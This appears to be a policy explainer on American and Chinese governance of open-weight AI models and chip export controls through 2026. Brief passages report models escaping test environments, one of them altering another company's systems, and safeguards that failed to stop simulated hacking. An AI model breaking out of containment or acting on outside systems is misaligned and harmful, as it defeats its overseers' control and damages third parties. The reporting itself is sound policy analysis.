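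The best evidence of harm from open models concerned sexual abuse. They had made it cheap and easy to produce realistic child sexual abuse material, and intimate images of real people without their consent, in quantities that could overwhelm the police. NTIA concluded that open models added to the risk already posed by closed models and older technology. But its inquiry covered only models with at least 10 billion parameters, and most of the models responsible were smaller. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator that could produce such material, had 860 million. A ban on publishing only the largest models would therefore not have covered most of the models causing this harm.

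NTIA expected open models to limit the concentration of power among companies that build AI products, but not among those that train the most advanced models, because few had the resources to train them. Meta expected to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, while leading universities had only hundreds. NTIA also warned that open models could make the industry look more competitive than it was. A large company might give a model away to set the industry standard, then profit from volunteers' improvements.

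NTIA gave misalignment little attention. In an endnote, it called loss of control an "as-yet speculative" risk and explained that AI agents could not yet carry out complex or open-ended tasks on their own. It recognised that open weights might matter because users could remove safeguards or give a model more permissions than its developer intended. It also counted alignment research among the benefits of openness. Researchers had used Meta's Llama 2, for example, to study how training on human feedback changes a model's behaviour. NTIA did not try to weigh these points against each other. That was defensible in mid-2024, but its assumption that agents were weak was out of date by the time of the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026.

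### Monitoring instead of restriction

NTIA (2024), published on 30 July, found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds for each kind of danger, and act if a model crossed one. The government might then ban the publication of certain weights or restrict something else, such as the materials for a weapon.

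An appendix illustrates how this could work for weapons. Officials would ask how much training a person needed to make a weapon with a model's help, and how easily that person could get the materials. If making the weapon required a specialised doctorate and a supplier that tracked purchases, they might do nothing. If a specialised master's degree was enough and no law restricted the materials, they would consider restricting either the weights or the materials. Because these thresholds measure total danger, officials could use them to detect small increases that add up. But NTIA offered them only as an example. Its main recommendation was to consider restrictions when marginal risks substantially outweighed marginal benefits.

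Monitoring also had a timing problem. Researchers mostly studied models that had already been released, so evidence that a model should have stayed closed might come only after its release. NTIA proposed using the best closed models as an early warning, since open models were likely to match them within months or years, an interval it called the "policymaking runway". If the runway lasted only a few months, officials would have just that long to detect a danger, agree on a response and find the legal power to act. NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor or respond effectively to many of the risks.

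The dispute is largely over what to do while the evidence is limited. NTIA argued that a ban would keep researchers from learning about the risks, and that a ban in one country would achieve little if others kept publishing. The argument for a ban is that publishing weights is irreversible, whereas a ban can be lifted later. NTIA's position was reasonable for the models of 2024, given how little extra danger it had found. It was riskier as a long-term policy because it relied on a monitoring capacity that the government had not yet built.

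### Closed weights in the AI Diffusion Rule

Six months later the Commerce Department did try to control weights, but only those of closed models. On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, its Bureau of Industry and Security announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which also limited exports of advanced chips. According to the bureau's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a company would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more, unless it qualified for an exception.

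The reasons concerned misuse and foreign rivals. In its rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that advanced models could help people make weapons of mass destruction, launch cyberattacks or conduct mass surveillance. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), BIS also thought weights would be even easier to smuggle than chips, because anyone who has copied them can send them around the world instantly.

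BIS would normally have granted licences for exports to 18 close partners and refused them for other destinations. Companies based in the United States or those partner countries could also have stored weights in most of the world without a licence if the facility met certain security standards. The rule also covered closed models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips made with American technology. Gibson Dunn points out that few advanced closed models would have fallen outside the rule, though it was unclear how BIS would enforce it overseas. The rule was meant to prevent misuse, but it would also have given the US government a say over where most of the world's leading closed models could go.

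Published weights needed no licence because, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains, US export regulations do not cover published software and technology. But BIS writes those regulations and had already applied them to some published encryption software, so exempting published weights was also a policy choice. In explaining the rule, BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, and noted that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones.

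The rule would also have relaxed its controls on closed models as open ones caught up. A closed model needed no licence if it was trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, companies could have exported a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 without a licence. This exemption followed the reasoning behind marginal risk, since guarding a model achieves little if people can download a better one. It had the same weakness, because a single publisher, even a foreign one, could have loosened the controls for everybody.

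Under the exemption, if BIS refused a company a licence to send its weights to a customer in China, the company could legally have posted them online, where that customer and everyone else could download them. Few companies would have done so just to avoid the rule, because they would have given away a model they wanted to sell. The controls could still have made private transfers harder, but they would not have affected companies like Meta that published models as a business strategy, even though safeguards are easiest to remove from open models. The rule could therefore have limited misuse only as long as open models remained much less capable than closed ones.

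The deadline for compliance was 15 May 2025, but companies never had to meet it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

### From spreading power to competing with China

President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on his first day in office. Three days later, in his own order (reproduced by Counsel Stack), he told officials to find any actions taken under Biden's order that hindered his policy and to suspend, revise or rescind them. He also asked for a plan to secure American dominance in AI, which the White House published on 23 July 2025 as the AI Action Plan.

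The plan repeated the familiar arguments for open models about startups, data privacy and academic research, but put more weight on strategy. It argued that open models might become global standards in some areas of business and research, which gives them "geostrategic value", and that the United States should therefore make sure the leading ones are American and reflect American values. The plan left each developer free to decide whether to publish its models. It proposed making computing power easier for startups and academics to obtain, and it asked NTIA, which a year earlier had wanted to monitor open models for danger, to help smaller businesses adopt them.

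NTIA had already made the strategic argument in 2024, when it suggested that foreign countries might not develop their own models if they could use American ones, and that this would help the United States set global norms. But it also worried that China would use American weights to improve its armed forces and get around the chip controls. At the time, many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. After DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, American officials had more reason to worry about the rest of the world adopting Chinese weights.

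This changed the goal of openness. Biden's order had called for a market in which small developers could compete and dominant firms could not use their chips, computing power and data to hold them back. Competing with China does not require such a market. If one American company's open model became the world standard, the United States would gain influence even if very few companies could train such models. Users would have more freedom than with a closed model, because they could keep and alter their own copies. But NTIA had warned that a single popular open model could create a "monoculture", in which many products share the same flaws.

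The strategic argument also makes it harder to restrict any open model. Under NTIA's approach, strong enough evidence of danger would justify a ban. But if the main aim is to stop Chinese models from spreading, every American restriction works against that aim, however dangerous the model. Each strong Chinese release also reduces the marginal risk added by the next American one. The Action Plan asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test leading models for national security risks, but it set no threshold for restricting weights. It also called for research into controlling AI systems, though its passage on open models does not mention misalignment. The voluntary system for reviewing new models that the government completed in August 2026 kept the exemption for open weights, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*.

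## What reopened the American fight over open weights in 2026?

Chinese companies reopened the fight by publishing models that were only months behind the best closed American ones. Kimi K3 caused the most alarm. The Chinese startup Moonshot AI launched it on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The White House accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model, and the Treasury threatened sanctions. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others lobbied against new limits on open models. The US government considered a ban but decided against it. In October, the Chinese government proposed export controls that could keep some Chinese models in the country.

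K3 weakened NTIA's 2024 case for leaving open models unrestricted, but it did more damage to the AI Action Plan's goal of having other countries build on American ones.

### How far behind the open models were

The size of the gap depends on the skill tested and the date of measurement. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared general ability using an index that scores models from different years on one scale. It counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well as the open model to when the open model's weights were published. By this method, K3 was 95 days behind. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, but 93 days behind by 3 December because no better open model had appeared. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found an average gap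 of four months in the first part of 2026.

Hacking ability matters more for misuse. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that attack as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI put the overall gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

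AISI warned that open models might not soon repeat the jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap between open and closed models near the top of AISI's range, which fits that warning.

AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested K3 and published the results on 23 July, four days before the weights were due. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32% on a test of turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result, which the strongest models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On the simulated network, K3 reached step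 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models.

Even so, K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. If that rate held, ten independent attempts would give an attacker about a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10). But one success is weak evidence for that rate, and the simulated network had no defenders. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself once someone had given it a way in.

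### The distillation charge

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. According to DW, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to make K3. Moonshot had allegedly switched between means of access to avoid detection, and had probably trained on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. In February, Anthropic had linked Moonshot to more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, involving hundreds of fake accounts.

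In a statement translated by CSET, China's Commerce Ministry rejected the charge outright and argued that distillation was common in both countries. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* points out that K3 often calls itself Claude and writes much as Claude does. This gives outsiders some evidence for the charge, but a model could also pick up such habits from the many Claude answers people have posted online.

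Anthropic's count is stronger evidence of copying, though it came months before Fable 5 existed. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 became available on 9 June, only five weeks before K3's launch, and the government's June order kept it offline for part of that time, so it could have influenced only the last stages of K3's training. The amount of copied text also suggests a late-stage role. At an average of 2,000 tokens each, 3.4 million exchanges would total about 7 billion tokens, less than 0.05% of what DeepSeek's base model trained on. Copied answers can't replace ordinary training, but they can cheaply teach a nearly finished model to reason and use tools.

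Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration supported open-source AI but would not tolerate theft. "Sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert distillation on an industrial scale, according to a post quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to train its next model, but people who had already downloaded K3 would still have it.

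The distillation charge against Moonshot was mainly about intellectual property and competition with China. K3 would be just as useful to a hacker if Moonshot had trained it without copying another model, so punishing distillation reduces misuse only by delaying later models.

### The industry letter and Anthropic's answer

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mistral and Andreessen Horowitz. They asked policymakers to help startups and researchers get computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They argued that open weights let a business choose a cheaper model for routine work, keep its data to itself and change suppliers. The letter does not mention China, though American threats against Chinese models had prompted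 it.

Most of the letter is about concentration of power. It describes a few closed models as single points of failure that leave critical technology with a few providers. The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights, but argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Misalignment comes up only in a remark that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. The signatories also had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, and many of the others sell products that are cheaper to build when the model is free.

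Anthropic replied on 27 July that it had never advocated a ban on open models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with the letter about access and competition but disputed its claim that wide access helps defenders. He argued that in biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian state would build the strongest AI and use it for conquest or repression, which it could do whether or not it published the weights. Anthropic therefore wanted tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two would also hold back Anthropic's competitors.

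### Restricting Chinese models

President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models, DW reported. Security officials had reason to worry about the models' combination of strong coding ability, low prices and weak guardrails. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible military uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

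But a ban would mostly affect law-abiding companies, which would lose a cheap supplier. As Amodei pointed out, someone planning a biological attack is unlikely to be a legitimate American business. The ban would also remove a competitor to American developers, which would concentrate the market further.

The arguments over whether a ban could be enforced are more evenly balanced. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that people share published weights around the world within minutes. MacCarthy answers that most users get models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on the big American clouds, and US law can reach both. Running one of the largest models at full capacity can also take millions of dollars of hardware, which supports MacCarthy's case. A small criminal group would usually have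 to rent that hardware, and a ban could stop American clouds from supplying it. But attackers could still use foreign clouds or smaller models, and some groups could afford their own machines. A ban would therefore hinder casual attackers but do little against determined ones. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

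Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. The Atlantic Council asks what would happen to a Chinese model improved by an American startup, or to a version hosted in Europe. This is already a practical problem, because PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* reports that the American maker of the coding tool Cursor has acknowledged building a product on a Moonshot model. A ban on Chinese models would need a threshold for how much fine-tuning creates a new model, as SB 1047 did.

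In November, *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examined how an American ban on open models would affect other countries' digital sovereignty, their control over the technology they depend on. A hospital in Kenya that runs a Chinese model on its own servers could ignore the ban, but if it rented an American cloud, it might have to move to a Chinese one. A ban would also give countries another reason to prefer Chinese open models to American closed ones. After the June order against Anthropic, former officials already expected more countries to do so, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

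Chinese weights do not make such countries fully independent either. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares them to telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, since China gives the model away and sells the technology around it. A government can escape that dependence if it can run the model on any supplier's hardware, but not if it buys the whole package from a single company.

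### Leaving open models alone

The opposing view is that restrictions only change who can easily get a capability. R Street's *Model Panic* argues that officials should ask whether limiting access to one provider controls a capability or merely sends people elsewhere. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules penalising open models would favour closed ones at home and leave leadership in open models to other countries.

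This argument is persuasive for a model that adds little to what attackers can already download, which is the marginal-risk test again. It is weaker for the first open model to reach a new level of danger. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Leaving every release alone gives defenders only the time that gap provides, and a few months may be too short for a hospital or water company to replace old software.

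Dean Ball attacked open weights on economic grounds. He had opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and later advised the White House on AI. By July 2026, however, he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which sells access to closed models. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier AI, and warned that a world dominated by them would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replied that both claims misunderstand how markets create value. It recommended a mix of open and proprietary models, partly so that defensive tools spread widely.

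Ball's mechanism is plausible, because a closed developer spends heavily on a model and has to earn the money back before a free one catches up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, report that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth, and that some people in the industry fear for the margins of frontier companies. But lower margins need not mean less investment. A company whose product stays ahead for only three months may cut its spending or spend more to release the next model sooner. Customers who pay less for AI may also use more of it and build businesses that need the best models.

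People who worry mainly about misalignment could see slower investment as a benefit, because slower progress at the frontier would leave more time for safety research. Ball's argument counts against open weights only if faster progress is the goal.

### One review for open and closed models

The voluntary federal review that began in August left out open-weight models. MacCarthy argues that the reasons for government checks on closed models also apply to open ones, and uses Meta as an example. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because of an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, which would have exempted it from review. K3 also escaped a test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. These incidents brought misalignment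 into the debate over open weights, where it had usually been absent.

A review of an open model can be useful if it tests what the model can do without its safeguards, since people can strip them out afterwards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a version of this in which the tested risk of each model determines how openly its developer may release it. Such testing answers the usual objection, that removable safeguards make review pointless, better than MacCarthy does. MacCarthy replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, though a closed developer can at least cut such users off.

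The assessment of K3 shows that such tests are feasible even for a foreign model. AISI and CAISI finished theirs within a week of the launch, when Moonshot had not yet released the weights. But they ran only a selection of their cyber tests, and neither could have made Moonshot delay the release if the results had been alarming.

A mandatory review would need that power, and so would face the same problem as a ban. The United States could bar Chinese models that fail the review from its market, which MacCarthy thinks would give Beijing a reason to cooperate. Amodei agrees that testing would have to be global to be effective, and sees China's own interest in preventing biological attacks as a basis for it. Until testing is global, a review would constrain American developers the most. It would also give officials a say over which models the public may have, so it would need published standards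 and a right of appeal to keep them from favouring particular companies.

### Building safer American open models

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority so that it does not leave the field to China. This would give businesses and foreign governments an alternative without taking anything away from them, but attackers would keep using the least restricted model they could find. The policy reduces misuse only indirectly, for example if Chinese developers widely adopt American methods.

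American open models would also have to be good enough for people to want them. Amazon published Ergo on 1 December. By Raschka's measure, it led the American open models but was 175 days behind the closed frontier and about three months behind K3.1 Pro.

Open models are also hard to safeguard against use in hacking. A developer can leave cyberattack material out of the training data, but hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which a company that wants to sell a coding model can't remove. An open model trained this way might still become good at hacking as its general programming ability improved. Filtering probably works better for biology, where the harmful knowledge is more specialised.

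### China's own debate

The Chinese government was having a similar argument. In early July its Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, including a possible bar on public release, according to CNAS (2026). On 17 July, the day after K3's launch, President Xi Jinping called for the world to encourage open source. Some observers took this as a decision in favour of open weights, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi also asked for security and controllability in the same speech, and ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Xi's phrase includes the danger of an AI system escaping human direction, among other things.

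China has practical reasons to publish model weights. Webster notes that limited chip supplies make it hard for Chinese companies to serve many users while training new models, and that free weights let others run the models for those users. Publication also brings startups attention, investors and staff. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would end the policy of open release, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely, but a model that threatened China's own computer networks might. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expected a system of tiers in August, with free release for basic models, a security review for frontier ones, and domestic use only for the most sensitive.

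On 16 October the Chinese government proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list, 23 of them in AI. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft covers models companies deploy on servers abroad, but that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

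That exception matters for countries that rely on open models. If Beijing withheld the weights of a future model, these countries would keep the older models they had already downloaded and could still rent the new one from a Chinese company, but the company could read their requests, raise the price or cut them off. A Chinese restriction would harm them more than an American one, because most of the strongest open models come from China. The CNAS commentary *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published that month, treated the draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for open models.

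### What the two governments had decided by December

On 24 July the tech journalist Tom Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that the administration seemed certain to add Chinese companies to the Entity List. By September the US government had "debated a ban and declined it", according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla had signed the industry letter, so it was describing a win for its own side. The decision left open models outside the voluntary review, but it did not rule out sanctions against individual companies for theft.

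Beijing's list was still a draft at the end of October, but a requirement to register some transfers in advance had applied since the day Beijing proposed the list, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that within a week, an account linked to Chinese state television announced that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro less than two weeks later.

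## What do the US chip export controls restrict, and why have they changed so often?

The US chip export controls require a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China, to Chinese companies elsewhere and to some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced them in October 2022 and has rewritten them repeatedly, partly because chipmakers kept designing products that fell just under the limits and Chinese companies could rent chips in countries the rules did not cover. Officials also disagreed about the aim. The Biden administration tried to keep advanced chips from China's armed forces, while the Trump administration has at times preferred to allow sales of older chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. Neither administration gave misalignment as a main reason for the controls.

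### How a chip comes under control

Most of Nvidia's AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, but US export law still covers them because the factories use American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled goods, which includes chips whose performance exceeds certain limits. Whether the seller of a listed chip needs a licence depends on where the chip is going, where the buyer's parent company is headquartered and how the chip will be used.

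BIS also decides how strictly to judge applications. Under a *presumption of denial* it refuses nearly all of them, while under *case-by-case review* it weighs each one. Officials can therefore loosen a control without taking the chip off the list. BIS can also issue final export rules without first publishing a proposal for comment (Federal Register, 2026). This lets it close a loophole before buyers can stockpile chips, but it also lets it reverse a rule just as easily.

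The main measure of a chip is its *total processing performance* (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. Multiplying by bit length stops a chip from looking more powerful just because it uses shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia's B200, from its Blackwell generation, is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but its TPP is 36,000 either way.

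*Memory bandwidth* is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory, measured in gigabytes per second. It matters most for running a finished model, because the chip must reread the model's active weights for each new piece of text. If those weights take up 70 gigabytes, the H20 can read them about 57 times a second and the H200 about 69 times, so the two chips would answer a single user at similar speeds. The H200 calculates almost seven times as fast, but that matters more for training.

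| Nvidia chip | 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Original threshold (TPP of 4,800) | January 2026 limits (TPP of 21,000 and 6,500 GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 trillion | 2,368 | 4,000 | About half | Under both |
| H200 | 989 trillion | 15,824 | 4,800 | 3.3 times | Under both |
| B200 | 2,250 trillion | 36,000 | 8,000 | 7.5 times | Over both |

### Closing loopholes, 2022 to 2024

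The October 2022 rule covered only chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The speed of this exchange matters when thousands of chips train one model together. BIS argued that China was using such chips to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason, saying that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

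Nvidia responded by slowing the connections on its best chips and selling these versions as the A800 and H800. The H800's TPP was more than three times the threshold, but Nvidia could sell it to China because its connection speed was below the limit.

BIS dropped that test in October 2023 and extended the licence requirement to more countries from which chips might reach China, and to Chinese-owned companies anywhere. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that the aim was to close loopholes and limit China's ability to buy or make chips critical for military advantage. BIS also added a measure called *performance density*, a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres, to prevent buyers from getting around the limit by combining many small, powerful chips. The controls could now cover chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their density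 was high enough, and less dense chips with a TPP of at least 2,400.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which fell 32 points below the 2,400 threshold and was not dense enough for the 1,600 threshold to apply. BIS had set no limit on memory bandwidth, so Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than its flagship, the H100. The H20 ran models well but was poorly suited to training them.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside a processor and feed it data. The controls were meant to impair China's ability to make its own advanced chips. Huawei could design AI processors but depended on foreign suppliers for this memory. The controls did not cover memory already built into a finished processor, so Nvidia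 could keep selling H20s that contained the kind of memory Huawei could no longer buy separately.

### Caps for most of the world

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended the chip controls from China and its likely suppliers to nearly every country, and would also have controlled the weights of closed models. The United States and 18 close partners would have faced no limit on the number of chips they could buy. China and other countries under a US arms embargo would have received almost none. Each remaining country, including India, Poland and Switzerland, would have had a cap through 2027 of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), or about 50,000 H200 chips at 15,824 TPP each. Small orders would not have counted towards the cap.

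Companies approved as meeting strict security standards could have exceeded the caps. But an approved American cloud company would have had to keep at least half its AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country outside the partner group.

*Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* says the controls aim to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries willing to take security measures. The caps were meant to prevent misuse, but they would have increased concentration of power, because officials in Washington would have decided how much computing power more than 100 countries could have. Even a well-run data centre in a democratic country would have needed American approval to grow beyond a certain size.

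On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Kharon, a firm that researches trade and sanctions risks, BIS argued that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and had damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Nvidia had made similar complaints. Neither reason was about whether the caps would have reduced misuse.

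BIS was slow to replace the rule. It sent a new version to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). The caps remained in the regulations, unenforced, until November 2026.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory or connection speeds, so a low total processing performance (TPP) was no longer enough to exempt a chip. Nvidia told investors that the government had cited the risk that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

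In July, the government reversed its policy and allowed sales of weaker chips to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers buy from China. He also argued that these sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the sales.

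The H20 chip was the same in August as in April. A government could reasonably conclude that it was too weak to be worth banning, but a 15% payment does nothing to prevent its use in a military supercomputer.

### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to approved customers in China if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. Sales of Blackwell chips remained barred. He promised that the arrangement would protect national security, create American jobs and preserve the country's lead in AI.

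BIS issued the rule for these sales on 13 January 2026, and it took effect two days later. It introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Federal Register text gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS apparently chose a limit just high enough to include it. The official reason for the rule was to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI.

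The BIS rule does not mention the 25% payment, but it helped the government collect the money. On 14 January Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States, including the H200. Under the rule, only exports from the United States qualified for the easier review, and an American laboratory had to test a sample of each shipment in the United States. Chips made in Taiwan therefore had to pass through the United States on their way to China, and incurred the tariff when they entered. Charging Nvidia directly for exporting them would have been legally risky because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

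Several conditions protected American customers and the American lead. The seller had to show that exports would not delay any American customer's order. Sales of a chip to China, measured in TPP, could not exceed half of what American customers had received since its launch. For example, if Americans had bought 600,000 H200s, Nvidia could have sold China up to 300,000.

Other conditions were meant to prevent misuse. The buyer could not use the chips for military, intelligence or weapons work, or let anyone else do so remotely. The seller had to give BIS a list of intended remote users connected with China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

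If the buyer rented out computing power, the seller also had to verify that neither the buyer nor its customers would transfer weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agreed. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese developer that rented licensed H200s from publishing the weights of a model it trained on them. The condition could have restricted the companies that publish the strongest open-weight models, although BIS did not present it as a limit on such models.

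### Why China did not want the chips

By mid-May 2026 Nvidia had sold no H200s to Chinese companies, largely because the Chinese government discouraged purchases. In July 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia over alleged ways to track or disable the H20. Nvidia denied having built any, and the regulators then pressed Chinese companies to avoid the chip. In January 2026 officials reportedly told customs agents not to let H200s in and told technology companies to buy them only when necessary.

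The main motive was probably to protect Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, which need sales to companies like Alibaba and Tencent to help pay for better designs. The reversals of 2025 had also shown that Washington might cut off supplies at short notice, and the American licence conditions would have made Chinese cloud companies disclose their customers to a foreign government. Lutnick's hope of keeping China dependent assumed that Chinese companies would be free to buy whatever the United States allowed.

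Nvidia may have sold some licensed H200s after May, but it is unclear how many. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported in December that Nvidia had "stopped selling" them, which suggests that it had sold some earlier. Nvidia told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it had earned $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter from less advanced chips.

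### The November 2026 rule

Under the January rule, BIS would presumptively refuse a licence for H200s going to a Chinese company's own data centre in Malaysia, but the company could usually rent the same chips from a Malaysian firm without a licence. The White House suspected that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips in Thailand.

In November, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (Reuters, 2026) reported that US authorities suspected Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner, of helping China obtain restricted chips, and suspected one of its executives of spying for China. Beijing denied the spying allegation. According to *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026), the first policy response was a new BIS rule that took effect on 19 November.

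The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP at one data centre or across several linked ones. That equals about 758 H200s or 333 B200s.

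The limit restricts leading developers more than small ones. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. Chips running at 40% of that speed would take about four months to perform the roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek's base model, but more than ten years to perform 10^26. A company could rent more computing power across several unconnected data centres. That would work well for serving customers but badly for training one large model, because the chips need to exchange data constantly during training.

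Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. The same chips can train a language model, so this exemption works only if data centres know what their customers are running.

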